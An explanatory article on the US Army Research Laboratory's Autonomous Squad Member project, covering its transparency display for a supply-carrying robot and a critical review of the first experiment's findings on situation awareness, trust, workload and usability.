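# The Autonomous Squad Member experiments: how a robot's display of its reasoning affected situation awareness, trust and usability

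## What was the Autonomous Squad Member, and why did it need to explain itself?

The Autonomous Squad Member (ASM) was a US military research project of the 2010s. The name also refers to the project's robot, a small, unarmed ground vehicle that carries supplies for an infantry squad and chooses its own route. Between about 2014 and 2019, the US Army Research Laboratory (ARL) and the University of Central Florida ran three experiments on the project's display, which showed squad members what the robot was doing, why, and the likely outcome. In all three, the robot was simulated and participants watched it on a screen.

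The Autonomous Squad Member was a robot meant to accompany a squad crossing dangerous country on foot to a rally point, where the squad would regroup. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) calls it a "robotic mule". Its intended user was the soldier who carried its display. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) describe an example from a woodland patrol. A small screen on a soldier's body armour starts to flash. The soldier looks down, sees that mortar fire has recently hit the path ahead and that a rock ledge shelters another route, and motions the squad onto that route. A dismounted soldier (one operating on foot, outside a vehicle) also has to watch the ground and the rest of the squad, and so can do little more than glance at the screen.

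Unlike a simple cart, the ASM needed such a screen because its behaviour could change without an order. *Goal Reasoning for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Gillespie, Molineaux and colleagues, 2015) describes a reconnaissance mission in which a squad moves between checkpoints until a sniper opens fire. The squad drops its plan and takes cover. Nobody has time to type new instructions into the robot, so its software has to work out what has happened from what its sensors pick up, including a shout of "Man down". Such a robot may halt or turn off the path at any moment, and unless the display shows why, the soldier watching it can only guess whether the robot has reacted sensibly or broken down.

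### Who ran the project and who paid for it

The Office of the Secretary of Defense funded the work through the Autonomy Research Pilot Initiative (ARPI). In June 2013 the Defense Department chose seven projects from more than 50 submissions (Cronk, 2013, *Cost-saving Pilot Programs to Support Warfighter Autonomy*). Officials said the seven would cost about $45 million in total over three years, which they did not consider a large sum for government research, and a spokeswoman stressed that none involved research on autonomous weapons. ARPI was meant to draw ideas from the department's own bench scientists and get the services working together, according to McNally (2016), in *Autonomy researchers discuss future recommendations*. ARL took part in six of the seven projects.

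ARL led the ASM project. The Naval Research Laboratory and a contractor, Knexus Research, worked on the software that assesses the situation and plans the robot's actions. Jessie Chen, a research psychologist at ARL, led the work on the display, together with the University of Central Florida's Institute for Simulation and Training. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a Defense Department briefing, listed among the project's aims a robot that could select new goals when something unanticipated happened, and a way for the humans on the team to understand its intent, performance, plans and reasoning.

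The three experiments concern the second strand. They tested how people responded to a display, not whether the navy laboratory's software made good decisions. In the first experiment, for instance, the robot was a small vehicle icon moving along a predefined path.

Boyce and colleagues reported that first experiment. Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues reported the second in a 2016 conference paper, *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member*, and Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen reported it in a 2017 journal article, *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*. Wright, Chen and Lakhmani reported the last in a 2020 journal article, *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction*. A U.S. Army news release, *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), describes that experiment as the third and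 final study of the project.

| Experiment | Published | What participants did | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | May 2015 (Boyce and colleagues) | 45 college students watched a map display of the robot's progress and answered questions about it | Three displays, one for each group of 15: current status; status plus reasons; status, reasons and projections with uncertainty |
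| Second | 2016 and December 2017 (Selkowitz and colleagues) | 60 participants watched the robot's display and also looked for threats in a virtual environment | Four displays, all of which every participant used: current state and plans; reasons added; projections added; uncertainty added |
| Third | 2019, in a journal issue dated June 2020 (Wright and colleagues) | Participants watched simulated squads, each with a robot, cross a training course, and rated the robots | Whether the robot made mistakes, and whether the display added the logic underlying its decisions |

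### What the soldier has to know and what the display has to show

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, use the term situation awareness (SA) for knowing what is going on around you. The standard account comes from the engineer Mica Endsley, who divided SA into three levels. At level 1, a person perceives what matters in their surroundings. At level 2, they understand what those things mean together, and at level 3, they can project what will happen next.

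Suppose the robot leaves the path and turns left. A soldier who notices the turn has level 1 awareness of it. A soldier who also understands that the robot is going round a ditch has level 2. A soldier who also expects the robot to reach the rally point ten minutes late and with less charge in its battery has level 3.

The levels build on one another, since a person has to see a turn before interpreting it. They also compete for attention. Boyce and colleagues, following Endsley, explain that someone who thinks only about the goal can miss a change in the surroundings. Focusing only on individual elements can lead to "attentional tunneling", in which the person forgets the goal. A detailed display could plausibly make this second problem worse.

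Situation awareness is a state of the person. To work out what a machine's display would have to contain to support it, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed the SAT model, named after the report's title. "Agent" is the field's word for a robot or program that selects its own actions in pursuit of a goal. "Agent transparency" is a property of the interface: how well it lets a person understand the agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. The model sorts the information into three levels of its own, which the detour illustrates:

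- **SAT level 1** covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. The display shows where the robot is, how much battery it has left, that it is heading for the rally point and that it is now taking a detour.
- **SAT level 2** covers the reasoning behind the action, including the constraints and affordances (features of the situation that hinder or help) that went into the plan. The display shows that there is a ditch ahead and that saving resources currently outweighs saving time in the robot's planning.
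- **SAT level 3** covers projected outcomes, with their likelihood and the uncertainty attached to them. The display shows an arrival ten minutes late, a forecast of the remaining battery, and a sign that the forecast is shaky because the map is a week old.

The original model thus includes uncertainty in level 3. The second experiment treated uncertainty separately, so the fullest display in that experiment is labeled SAT 1+2+3+U.

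The model drew on Endsley's levels and two other sources. One was the beliefs, desires and intentions framework for building software agents, which separates what an agent takes to be true from what it aims at and what it has committed to doing. The other was the work of the engineer John Lee, who argued that people need to see a machine's purpose, process and performance, and the history of all three, presented simply enough not to overwhelm them.

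Endsley's levels of awareness build on one another, but Chen and colleagues treated the similar SAT levels as separate kinds of information that a designer can combine as needed. They suggested that levels 1 and 3 might be enough when time is short. A level 3 display does not guarantee level 3 awareness, because a forecast on the screen helps only someone who looks at it, understands the symbol and remembers it long enough to act. The experiments were designed mainly to test whether people take in the extra information.

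Chen and colleagues also predicted that more information would mean more mental work, because the person would have more to read and process. The software could offset part of that work by doing calculations the person would otherwise have to do, such as estimating a plan's chance of success. The researchers did not claim to know the net effect, and asked for studies of it.

### Why the goal is calibrated trust

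Chen and colleagues wanted the display to produce calibrated trust, a match between how far a person trusts a machine and how reliable the machine is. The 2014 report is explicit that the display was not there to make soldiers trust the robot, since a person who better understands an unreliable machine ought to trust it less.

Boyce and colleagues followed Lee and Katrina See in defining trust as the attitude, held under uncertainty and vulnerability, that an agent will help a person reach their goals. Too much trust leads to misuse, in which people stop monitoring the machine and overlook problems it has not flagged, or follow it when other signs show it is wrong. Too little leads to disuse, in which people ignore a machine that would have helped them.

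Chen and colleagues use a matrix to sort the possible outcomes by whether the machine's suggestion is accurate and whether the person accepts or overrides it. The labels "hit", "miss", "false alarm" and "correct rejection" come from signal detection theory, a method for scoring yes-or-no judgments; here the "signal" is an accurate suggestion. The last column applies the matrix to the ditch example, in which the robot's software proposes a ten-minute detour because the map shows a ditch that the vehicle cannot cross. The suggestion is accurate if the ditch is still there and inaccurate if engineers have since filled it in.

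| Suggestion | Person's response | Use of the machine | Trust | Detection term | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accepts | Proper use | Calibrated | Hit | The robot goes round and arrives safely |
| Accurate | Overrides | Disuse | Distrust | Miss | The soldier sends it straight on and it gets stuck |
| Inaccurate | Overrides and corrects it | Proper disuse | Calibrated | Correct rejection | The soldier sends it straight on and saves ten minutes |
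| Inaccurate | Accepts | Misuse | Overtrust | False alarm | The robot makes a pointless detour |
| Inaccurate | Overrides, but wrongly | Error | Error | Error | The soldier sends it by a third way, into a marsh |

The fifth row shows that doubting the robot at the right moment is not enough if the soldier's own alternative is also bad. Well-calibrated trust therefore can't make up for knowing nothing about the ground.

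Calibration requires more than matching the rate of acceptance to the robot's reliability. Suppose that eight of every ten suggestions are accurate, and that overriding an inaccurate one always leads to a good outcome. A soldier who accepts everything gets eight good outcomes in ten, while one who overrides everything gets two. A soldier who has learned that the robot is right 80 percent of the time, and therefore accepts eight suggestions in ten at random, averages 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8 good outcomes, which is worse than accepting everything.

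To do better than eight, the soldier has to know something about the particular case, for example that this detour is based on an old map and the last one was not. Displaying the robot's reasons and uncertainty could supply that knowledge, which a plain reliability figure would not, and this is the best argument for including them. A 2018 statement from ARL, *Army scientists improve human-agent teaming by making AI agents more transparent*, also describes calibration case by case, as accepting the agent's plan when it is correct and rejecting it when it is incorrect.

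Chen and colleagues also distinguished "reliance", how far a person depends on the agent for information, from "compliance", whether the person follows its suggestions. An operator who consults only the agent but seldom follows its advice has high reliance and low compliance. A soldier without time to check a map or radio for a report may have to rely heavily on the agent, in which case a better display could improve only compliance.

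The experiments do not fit this theory neatly. The first tested the hypothesis that more transparency would raise trust, a year after the 2014 report had warned against expecting this. The two positions are compatible only if the robot is reliable and people begin by trusting it too little. In addition, participants in all three experiments could only watch the robot, not command it. They never accepted or overrode a plan, so the researchers had no such choices to sort into the cells of the matrix. They instead asked participants how much they trusted the robot. Whether a higher rating is desirable depends on how well the robot performs, which only the third experiment varied.

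### How the researchers measured awareness, trust, workload and usability

**SA probes** are questions that test what a participant knows about the situation during the task. In the first experiment they included "Which resources are currently green?", which tests simple perception, and "Why were the resources reduced?", which tests understanding. Each probe appeared three times in each of six scenarios, and a participant's score for each probe was the average share of correct options chosen over those 18 occasions.

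The best-known way to administer such questions is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or **SAGAT**. The experimenter freezes the simulation at moments the participant cannot predict, blanks the screens so that the participant cannot look up the answers, asks what was happening, and checks the responses against the true state of the simulation. However, this method interrupts the task and depends partly on memory, whereas a soldier in the field could look at the display again. The second experiment used SAGAT-style questions.

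On the **Jian trust scale**, which Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues published in 2000, people rate statements about an automated system from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Boyce and colleagues gave participants an 11-item version before and after the task to see whether trust had changed. They also used a 16-item version with separate items for four jobs a machine can do: gathering or filtering information, integrating and displaying it, suggesting or making decisions, and carrying out actions. This is useful because a person may trust a robot to report what its sensors detect but not to choose a route. On a third questionnaire, a shortened form of one by Kristin Schaefer, participants estimated what percentage of the time the robot would behave in various desired ways. They first filled it in after seeing only a picture of the robot, which gave a baseline for how trusting they were.

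The **NASA Task Load Index** (NASA-TLX) measures workload, the mental effort a task demands, by self-report. People rate a task they have just finished on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Researchers combine the ratings into one score, usually out of 100. Participants in the first experiment completed the index after every scenario and also gave quick workload ratings midway through the task. Like any self-report measure, it can miss effort that people do not notice.

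The **System Usability Scale** (SUS) consists of ten statements about a system, each with five possible answers from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The answers are converted to a score from 0 to 100, which is not a percentage. The score measures whether people found the system satisfactory to use, and a display can score well without improving anyone's situation awareness. Boyce and colleagues included the scale partly to distinguish the effect of the information from the effect of disliking the interface.

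**Eta squared** (η²) is a statistic for the size of an effect. A significance test indicates whether a difference between displays is larger than chance would easily produce, but a tiny difference can pass that test if there are enough participants. Eta squared gives the share of all the variation in scores that goes with the difference between conditions:

η² = (variation between conditions) ÷ (total variation)

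An eta squared of 0.10 means that a tenth of the variation in trust ratings, for example, is associated with which display people used. The rest is associated with everything else, including how trusting each person is. By a common rule of thumb, 0.01 is small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large. Many papers report partial eta squared, which removes other known sources of variation from the total before dividing. When every participant uses every display, as in the second experiment, those sources include stable differences between people, so partial eta squared can be much larger than eta squared for the same data.

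## How does the display turn the robot's decisions into icons?

For each decision, the Autonomous Squad Member's display used three icons to show the robot's current action, the main reason for it and the expected downside. It left out most of what went into the decision, so anyone using the icons needs to know what they stand for and what they omit.

### The decision process behind the icons

The robot's software followed a design called goal-driven autonomy, in which a program can change what it is trying to achieve as well as how it goes about it. An ordinary planning program receives a goal and works out a series of actions. A goal-driven program also records what it should observe if the plan is working, and then runs through a loop:

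1. It compares what its sensors report with what the plan led it to expect.
2. If the two differ, it looks for an event that would explain the difference.
3. It proposes goals that suit the explanation.
4. It decides which goals to add, keep or drop, and plans again.

Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, evaluated a program of this kind called ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events). They found that it performed well in a complex simulated environment and that every component contributed to its performance.

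Goal-driven autonomy is designed for surprises that require the robot to change its goal as well as its route. When the robot finds a ditch across its path, it still has to reach the rally point and only needs a new route. When a sniper fires and the squad takes cover, the robot has to set that goal aside for the moment, because driving on to the next checkpoint would leave the squad behind.

The robot's choice also depends on motivators, the considerations that favor one decision over another. In the simplest case, a motivator works like a thermostat. *Anticipatory Thinking* (2019) gives the example of a rover whose battery falls to a set threshold. The program then creates the goal of a full battery, and a planner works out that the rover must drive to the power source and plug in.

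The ASM had several motivators that could conflict. Finishing the present mission, for instance, competed with staying able to carry out later ones. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, the robot ranked its motivators using information about its surroundings, the outcomes of its past actions, its remaining resources and the state of the squad. It then selected an action, such as moving forward, going round an obstacle or seeking cover, and predicted how that action would affect its resources. The display showed only the top-ranked motivator.

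A related program from the Naval Research Laboratory, Motivated ARTUE, illustrates how software can do this weighing with simple arithmetic. Each motivator has an urgency, which depends on the current situation. Each plan has a fit with each motivator, which is how well the plan's expected results would satisfy it. The program multiplies and adds:

score of a plan = sum, over all motivators, of (urgency × fit)

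Motivated ARTUE used the score to choose between goals, but the same sum can compare two routes. Here it is for the ditch, with invented figures:

| Motivator | Urgency | Fit of going round | Fit of driving through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Saving resources | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| **Score** | | **0.84** | **0.52** |

Going round wins comfortably, and the display would show saving resources as the motivator. If the urgency of saving time rises to 0.79, perhaps because the squad is running late, the scores become 0.96 and 0.87. The decision is now close, and a soldier might well want to reverse it, but saving resources is still slightly ahead, so the icon would be the same.

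### How much of this ran as software

By May 2015, Gillespie and colleagues had much of the decision process running in simulation. They demonstrated it by tracing the shout of "Man down" through their agent's five components. The Natural Language Interpreter, which handled a small vocabulary of mission phrases, turned the shout into the facts that there was a person, who was on the robot's team and was injured. The Explanation Generator then produced two possible explanations: somebody had just shot an unidentified person, or the injury was old and the speaker was only now mentioning it.

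The Plan Recognizer compares people's actions with a library of known plans. At first it missed the change in the squad's goals. After one squad member took up a defensive position at a tree, it correctly recognized that two members were responding to a sniper.

The robot had one fixed goal, and the Goal Selector could not yet choose a new one. That ability, which gives goal-driven autonomy its name, remained future work. Gillespie and colleagues planned to start with expert-supplied rules for switching goals, because a robot that adopted the wrong goal could spoil the squad's mission. The Plan Generator could already produce a new plan when a change in the surroundings made the old one unworkable, which is all that going around a ditch requires.

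The team scripted the demonstration and left formal measurement of each component for later. The demonstration therefore shows that the components could pass information to one another on a prepared example, but it gives little evidence of how often they would be right. The team later described a Goal Selector that could change the robot's goal when the squad's goals changed, for example from patrolling to retreating. By then, they were connecting the agent to the display.

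In the first experiment, the robot's path was fixed in advance. Cha, Barnes and Chen (2019), in *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs*, describe the second as a simulation of the agent's architecture. So in both experiments, the icons represented the kind of decisions the software was supposed to make, rather than decisions it had made during the session.

This has advantages for an experiment, since the researchers know what is happening in the scenario and can score answers against it. But it left out a harder test of the icons, which is whether they could show several competing explanations of an event. Working software of the kind Gillespie and colleagues built often holds several explanations at once, though theirs passed along only the most plausible one. The ASM's icons could mark doubt about an outcome or a location, but not about what a shout had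 meant.

### The design ideas of 2014

In 2014, Chen and colleagues planned for the goal-driven software to send the events it generated to a "transparency module", which would present them according to the SAT model. They surveyed several ways to show the information visually, and much of the later display is based on that survey.

Their general approach was ecological interface design, which the engineers Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente developed for complex machinery such as process plants. The designer represents an abstract property with a feature people can see immediately, such as line thickness or icon size. Chen and colleagues cite a proposal for controlling several unmanned vehicles, in which larger icons mark vehicles that will arrive sooner and fainter icons mark those less suited to the job. An operator can see at a glance why the software did not choose the nearest vehicle, without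 looking up speeds and equipment in separate menus.

People perceive some visual features before they deliberately attend to them. Chen and colleagues include number, length, hue and size in their list of these features. The ASM display later showed losses as rows of coloured blocks, which rely on number and hue.

Some meanings have no obvious visual form, however. Boyce and colleagues, who also drew on Rasmussen, distinguish between things a person can perceive directly, signs that depend on a convention, and symbols that need interpretation. A drawing of a battery is a familiar convention, but any drawing of "saving resources matters more than saving time" will need some explaining because it compares two abstract priorities.

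#### Pictograms and map icons

Chen and colleagues proposed showing the robot's reasoning with pictograms, simple drawings that convey an action or activity. They relied on a 2010 study by Ros Dowse and colleagues, which found that drawings worked when they were simple, had a clear focus and reflected familiar experience. Those drawings were about the side effects of HIV medicines and were meant for people with limited literacy. The advice is sensible for a busy soldier too, but the study is not evidence that people can read a robot's motives from a picture at a glance.

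The pictograms were to lie on a Google Earth view of the possible routes, in three styles:

- **Needs** marked information the robot lacked. A blue icon with a cell tower meant that it needed to know more about signal strength, and perhaps wanted the operator to confirm that there would be a signal.
- **Hazards** warned that going through an area could harm the robot. Rough ground, for example, might make it overheat.
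- **Affordances** marked features that would help. A green eye meant that nothing restricted the robot's line of sight, which matters to a machine that gathers much of its information by looking.

The needs icon is the most unusual of these because it would have shown the soldier a gap in the robot's knowledge that the soldier might be able to fill. The first experiment kept the hazards and affordances, which appeared as red and green zones on its map.

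#### Forecasts and uncertainty

For forecasts, the 2014 report drew on "trendicons", an idea from Harvey Smallman and Maia Cook. A trendicon combines more than one quantity in a single symbol. For example, a triangle can show a soldier whether something is rising or falling, while its colour shows the overall health of the system.

Chen and colleagues also warned against putting too much information into one icon. Their example was another team's icon, the DICON, which used panels, colours and positions to combine five kinds of evidence about risk and trust. Users would need a long time to learn its many possible combinations, and two versions with different meanings could look almost identical.

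Uncertainty was even harder to depict. People handle probabilities badly, particularly near the ends of the scale. A rise from 95 to 99 percent looks slight, but it moves the odds from 19:1 to 99:1. Chen and colleagues concluded that pictures generally convey relative uncertainty better than numbers do, though they said the literature was far from clear on the best method. The methods they considered included changing an icon's opacity, shrinking it, moving it away from the centre and breaking up its shape.

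A 2002 study by Richard Finger and Ann Bisantz, which Cha and colleagues summarise, gives some experimental support for this approach. People had to decide whether an icon stood for something hostile, drawn as a skull and crossbones, or friendly, drawn as a dove. Those who saw only a degraded icon did better than those who also saw a probability beside it. However, identifying an object is simpler than judging how much battery a detour might use.

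In the ASM displays that ARL built, solid meant certain and see-through meant uncertain. This reversed the 2014 text, in which Chen and colleagues listed "more opacity" as the way to represent uncertainty, but it is surely the more natural reading.

### What each icon means

The at-a-glance module, a small panel in the upper left corner of the display, is part of the redesign that followed the first experiment. Its three icons correspond to the three SAT levels, and Cha and colleagues call this kind of presentation a pictorial narrative.

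| Element | What it shows | SAT level |
|---|---|---|
| Action icon | What the robot is doing under its current plan, such as moving forward or going round an obstacle | 1 |
| Motivator icon | The consideration that weighs most in that choice, such as time or resources | 2 |
| Outcome icon | What the action is expected to affect, such as the battery | 3 |
| Solid red blocks beside the outcome icon | How severe the effect will be, from one block (slight) to three (severe) | 3 |
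| Semi-opaque red blocks | Additional loss that may or may not happen | 3, uncertainty |
| Area drawn around a hazard or other event, outside the module | Where the event is, with a see-through area if the robot is unsure of the extent or position | 3, uncertainty |

Semi-opaque blocks show uncertainty about how much the robot will lose, while see-through areas show uncertainty about where something is. A soldier would act differently on each. For example, the robot may have the exact location of a ditch but only a very uncertain estimate of how much charge the detour will take. It may also predict with confidence that mortar fire would be disastrous but be unable to pinpoint where the shells are falling, in which case the squad should stay well away from the whole neighbourhood.

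The rest of the display put the module in context by showing the robot's location, its current resource levels, the events it had detected around it and its assessment of what the squad was doing. This assessment lets a person notice when the robot has misread the squad. If the squad has taken cover but the display shows it moving, the robot's next action may be wrong even if its reasoning from that mistaken premise is sound. All four display versions in the second experiment included this context, but they differed in whether they added the motivator, the forecasts and the uncertainty.

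Showing losses as red blocks doesn't fully follow the advice in the 2014 report. Chen and colleagues recommended presenting military outcomes in terms of success rather than failure, because people react strongly to losses and will take risks to avoid them. Blocks showing the charge left after the detour would have followed that advice more closely. However, the soldier has to watch for losses, and a row of red blocks is quick to count. Testing which version leads to better decisions would take a different experiment, because participants in these could only watch the robot.

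The module was deliberately sparse, with no list of rejected actions and no written explanation. The ASM was for a squad that might come under fire at any moment. Cha and colleagues compare its display with the one for IMPACT, another project in the same Defense Department programme, in which an operator planned how to use many unmanned vehicles to defend a base. IMPACT's operators had two minutes for each planning decision, and their screen had room for competing plans, graphs and text.

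### How the team tested and changed the icons

Little has been published about how the icons were tested. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* calls them "user-tested" but gives no method, number of testers or results. The designers probably tried the icons on some people, but it is unclear whether people could identify each one without training. This matters most for the motivator icon, since "time" might suggest that the robot is saving time, is short of time or expects a delay.

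Cha and colleagues say that active-duty soldiers contributed insights to the prototypes. Army researchers asked soldiers, for example, what the robot should do and what information they would want during a mortar attack or sniper fire. Their answers help a designer decide what to put on the screen, but they do not show whether a soldier can understand a given icon. Cha and colleagues report that the researchers had to simplify the displays because the participants were university students without military experience. The icons are therefore a compromise between what a squad would need and what a student could learn in a short training session.

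The best-documented change to the display came between the first and second experiments. The first display put coloured panels for the robot's resources beside a map with zones, and its fullest version added more panels for the forecast. Each panel was green, yellow or red, and the designers made the colour semi-opaque when the forecast was uncertain. The same panel therefore showed both the size of a loss and the uncertainty about it. A faint yellow panel could mean a moderate loss that might not happen, or a loss that might turn out smaller.

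Separate blocks largely remove that ambiguity. Each block has its own opacity, so the display can mark part of a loss as certain and part as doubtful. The redesign also lets the display show a forecast with or without its uncertainty. The first experiment always showed the two together, so the researchers could not tell which had affected people.

In 2019, Cha and colleagues criticised the motivator icon because, even after the redesign, it did not show how heavily the robot weighted its different goals or how it had ranked them. With the invented figures for the ditch, a clear preference and a near tie produce the same icon. Cha and colleagues suggested letting users call up the underlying logic and adding features to help them recognise and diagnose errors. Showing the logic only on request would keep the panel quick to read, but it would help only a soldier who had the time and a free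 hand to open it.

### Reading a detour from the icons

Suppose the robot detects the ditch, which its planned route did not account for. The software registers a discrepancy, attributes it to an out-of-date map and keeps the rally point as its goal. Saving resources again outweighs saving time, so the robot turns left and takes the ten-minute detour.

The action icon on the module now shows the robot going round an obstacle, so the soldier can tell that the turn is deliberate and not a steering failure. The motivator icon shows resources, which are the reason the robot has accepted a delay. A soldier who knows that the squad must reach the rally point within five minutes can see from the motivator icon that the robot's priorities no longer match the squad's, without knowing how the planner works.

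The outcome icon is a battery with one solid red block and one semi-opaque red block beside it. Cha and colleagues use this same combination as their example. The robot is certain to lose one level of energy and may lose a second. In general, if there are *s* solid blocks and *u* semi-opaque blocks, then

*s* ≤ levels lost ≤ *s* + *u*

Here the robot will lose one or two levels. Two solid blocks would mean that it will certainly lose two levels. By the same rule, two semi-opaque blocks would mean that it might lose two levels, one or none.

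The faint block shows that the robot might lose one more level, but not how likely that is, so it shouldn't be read as half a level or as a 50 percent chance of losing a whole one. The average loss is 1.1 levels if the chance of the additional loss is 10 percent and 1.9 if it is 90 percent, but the picture is identical. The blocks also don't show how much charge the robot has left. The soldier has to check the resource levels elsewhere on the display for that, and a hurried reader could easily mistake two red blocks next to a battery for a gauge that is running low.

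The range is still useful when the soldier can compare it with a limit. Suppose the robot has three levels of charge and will need two for the rest of the journey after the detour. It will arrive if it loses one level on the detour, but will stop short with the squad's supplies on board if it loses two. The soldier can see that the faint block matters without knowing the probability, and could have the squad unload the most important supplies before the robot sets out. If the robot had five levels of charge, the same faint block would hardly matter.

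The best response to uncertainty depends on its cause, which the module does not show. Cha and colleagues report that in one of the IMPACT experiments, marking an outcome as uncertain was especially useful when the display could also give the reason, such as the unknown condition of a road. The ASM's faint block might come from an old map, soft ground or an ageing battery. Someone could walk ahead to check the ground, but that would not help if the battery were the cause.

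## What did the first experiment find when a map showed status, reasons and forecasts?

The first experiment tested a display that preceded the three-icon module and showed coloured status icons beside a map. It found no good evidence that reasons or forecasts improved situation awareness. Participants who saw reasons came to trust automation slightly more, but those who also saw forecasts did not. Workload and usability did not differ reliably between displays. Only 15 people used each display, so the experiment could easily have missed effects large enough to matter to a designer.

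### The task and the three displays

Boyce and colleagues recruited 48 college students and paid them $15 an hour. Three produced incomplete data, which left 45 participants with an average age of 21. The researchers randomly assigned 15 to each display and trained them for about 45 minutes. Participants then watched the robot's icon cross the map in six scenarios of ten waypoints each, shown in the same order to everyone. Their notional job was to keep the rest of the squad informed about the robot, which in practice meant answering questions about it.

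The participants had no other task, and the researchers kept a camera on each of them in case anyone fell asleep. Having no other task favoured the fuller displays, because it left participants plenty of time to read every icon.

Group 1 saw four status icons, for the robot's perception, battery, mechanical condition and communication, coloured from green (good) through yellow to red (poor). Group 2 saw the same icons and also coloured zones on the map, which marked conditions that could harm or help the robot:

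| Zone | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Shelling | Enemy shelling possible | Fire support from friendly units possible |
| Communication | Jamming devices in the area | Clear and consistent communication |
| Terrain | Difficult or impassable ground | Smooth ground |

Group 3 saw everything group 2 saw, plus a second set of four icons that showed the predicted level of each resource at the end of the scenario. The zones on its map were see-through where the information was uncertain.

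The zones were "reasons" only in a loose sense. The robot followed a fixed path, so it had no choice of route to explain, and the screen didn't show what it was trying to save or avoid. Participants could still connect a loss with its cause. If the communication icon turned yellow while the robot was in a red communication zone, jamming was the obvious explanation. The experiment therefore tested whether people can read causes off a map, not whether they can follow a robot's priorities, which the display began to show only when the motivator icon was added later.

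### Did participants understand more?

Each of the eight SA probes had one, two or three correct options, so an answer could be partly right. For example, if the battery and communication icons were both green and a participant named only the battery, the answer scored 0.5. The table gives each group's average score.

| Question | Group 1 (status) | Group 2 (reasons added) | Group 3 (forecasts added) | Used to compare all three groups? |
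|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which resources are currently green? | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.87 | Yes |
| Which resources were last reduced? | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.76 | Yes |
| Which resource does the robot need to be least concerned about? | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.77 | Yes |
| How many times have you stopped to answer questions? | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.68 | No |
| When was the last time your current status changed? | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.64 | Yes |
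| How many hazard zones are currently visible? | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.89 | No |
| What type of hazard did the robot last go through? | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.81 | No |
| Why were the resources reduced? | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.79 | No |

The fuller displays' higher scores in the last three rows do not come from a fair comparison. Group 1 had no zones on its map, so its correct answer to those questions was "I don't know". Its score of 0.31 on the final question therefore reflects how often its members admitted that they could not tell, rather than how well they understood the losses.

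The correlations between answers support this reading. In group 1, participants who were better at naming the green resources tended to be worse at naming the last hazard (a correlation of −0.58). In group 2, which could see the hazards, the correlation was strongly positive (0.89). Perhaps the more attentive members of group 1 saw the communication icon drop, sensibly guessed that jamming was the cause, and got no credit.

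Boyce and colleagues decided after an initial analysis that these three questions were unfair to group 1, and left them out of the comparison of all three groups. They also left out the question about how many times participants had stopped, which has little to do with the robot, because scores on it varied much more within group 1 than within the other groups.

For the remaining four questions, the researchers used a multivariate analysis of variance, which tests several scores at once. The result was significant (p = 0.014), and they took it as partial support for their hypothesis that awareness would rise with each level of information. But the groups' average scores on the four questions were 0.782, 0.784 and 0.760, and the group with the most information had the lowest. After correction for multiple comparisons, no two groups differed significantly on any single question.

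These results are compatible because the multivariate test can detect any difference between the groups' patterns of scores. Group 1 was best at naming the green resources, group 2 at naming the resources last reduced, and group 3 at recalling when the status last changed. Differences like these can produce a significant result even if no group is better informed overall. The reported effect size of 0.37 would be very large by the usual rule of thumb, but it measures how far the patterns differ rather than how much any display helped. The researchers also chose the four questions after they had begun analysing the data, which makes the p-value less reliable.

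The probes do show that people could read the zones. After a short training session, groups 2 and 3 explained the robot's losses correctly at least about four times in five. That is a modest result, since the answer was on the screen, but the display would be useless if people could not do this.

#### Did the forecasts add anything?

A separate comparison of groups 2 and 3 could include questions about the zones, because both groups had zones. It used six of the eight questions and found no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.978).

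The experiment could not show whether forecasts helped people predict what came next, because none of its eight questions was about the future. The questions covered what the screen was showing, what had just happened, and why, so a participant who understood every predicted level would not have scored higher for it. The experiment could still show whether forecasts got in the way of understanding the present.

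They may have gotten in the way on one question, "Which resources were last reduced?", where group 2 scored 0.87 and group 3 scored 0.76. Boyce and colleagues left this question out of the two-group comparison because group 3's scores were more spread out. Welch's t-test, which allows for unequal spread, gives a p-value of about 0.005 from the published means and standard deviations.

That figure calls for some caution because it was singled out after looking at all 24 possible comparisons (eight questions for each of three pairs of groups). Still, there is a plausible explanation. Group 3 had to watch two similar sets of four icons and could easily have mistaken a change in a forecast for a change in the robot's present condition. The researchers suggested presenting predictions more distinctly in future.

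### Did participants trust the robot more?

The table gives the main questionnaire results. The first trust scale runs from 11 to 77 and the other measures from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Test for a difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in automation, before and after | 54.6, 52.7 | 57.2, 60.7 | 61.5, 60.1 | p = 0.045 (change in trust) |
| Percentage of the time the robot will behave as desired, before and after | 65.6, 65.3 | 75.3, 79.0 | 73.8, 73.0 | p = 0.677 (change in estimate) |
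| Workload | 38.1 | 37.2 | 41.4 | No significant difference |
| Usability | 66.5 | 78.4 | 70.4 | p = 0.096 |

The first row shows the experiment's main positive finding. Trust rose by 3.5 points in group 2, or about a third of a point per question on a seven-point scale, and fell slightly in the other two groups. These changes differed just enough to be statistically significant. When the researchers compared the groups in pairs and corrected for making three comparisons, no pair differed significantly.

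The wording of the questionnaire is a more serious problem. Boyce and colleagues describe the scale as a measure of trust in the system, and one appendix lists items about "the system". But the form they reproduce has statements about automation in general, such as "I can trust automated systems". An hour with a robot that behaves sensibly might improve a participant's opinion of automation, but that opinion is an indirect measure of trust in that robot.

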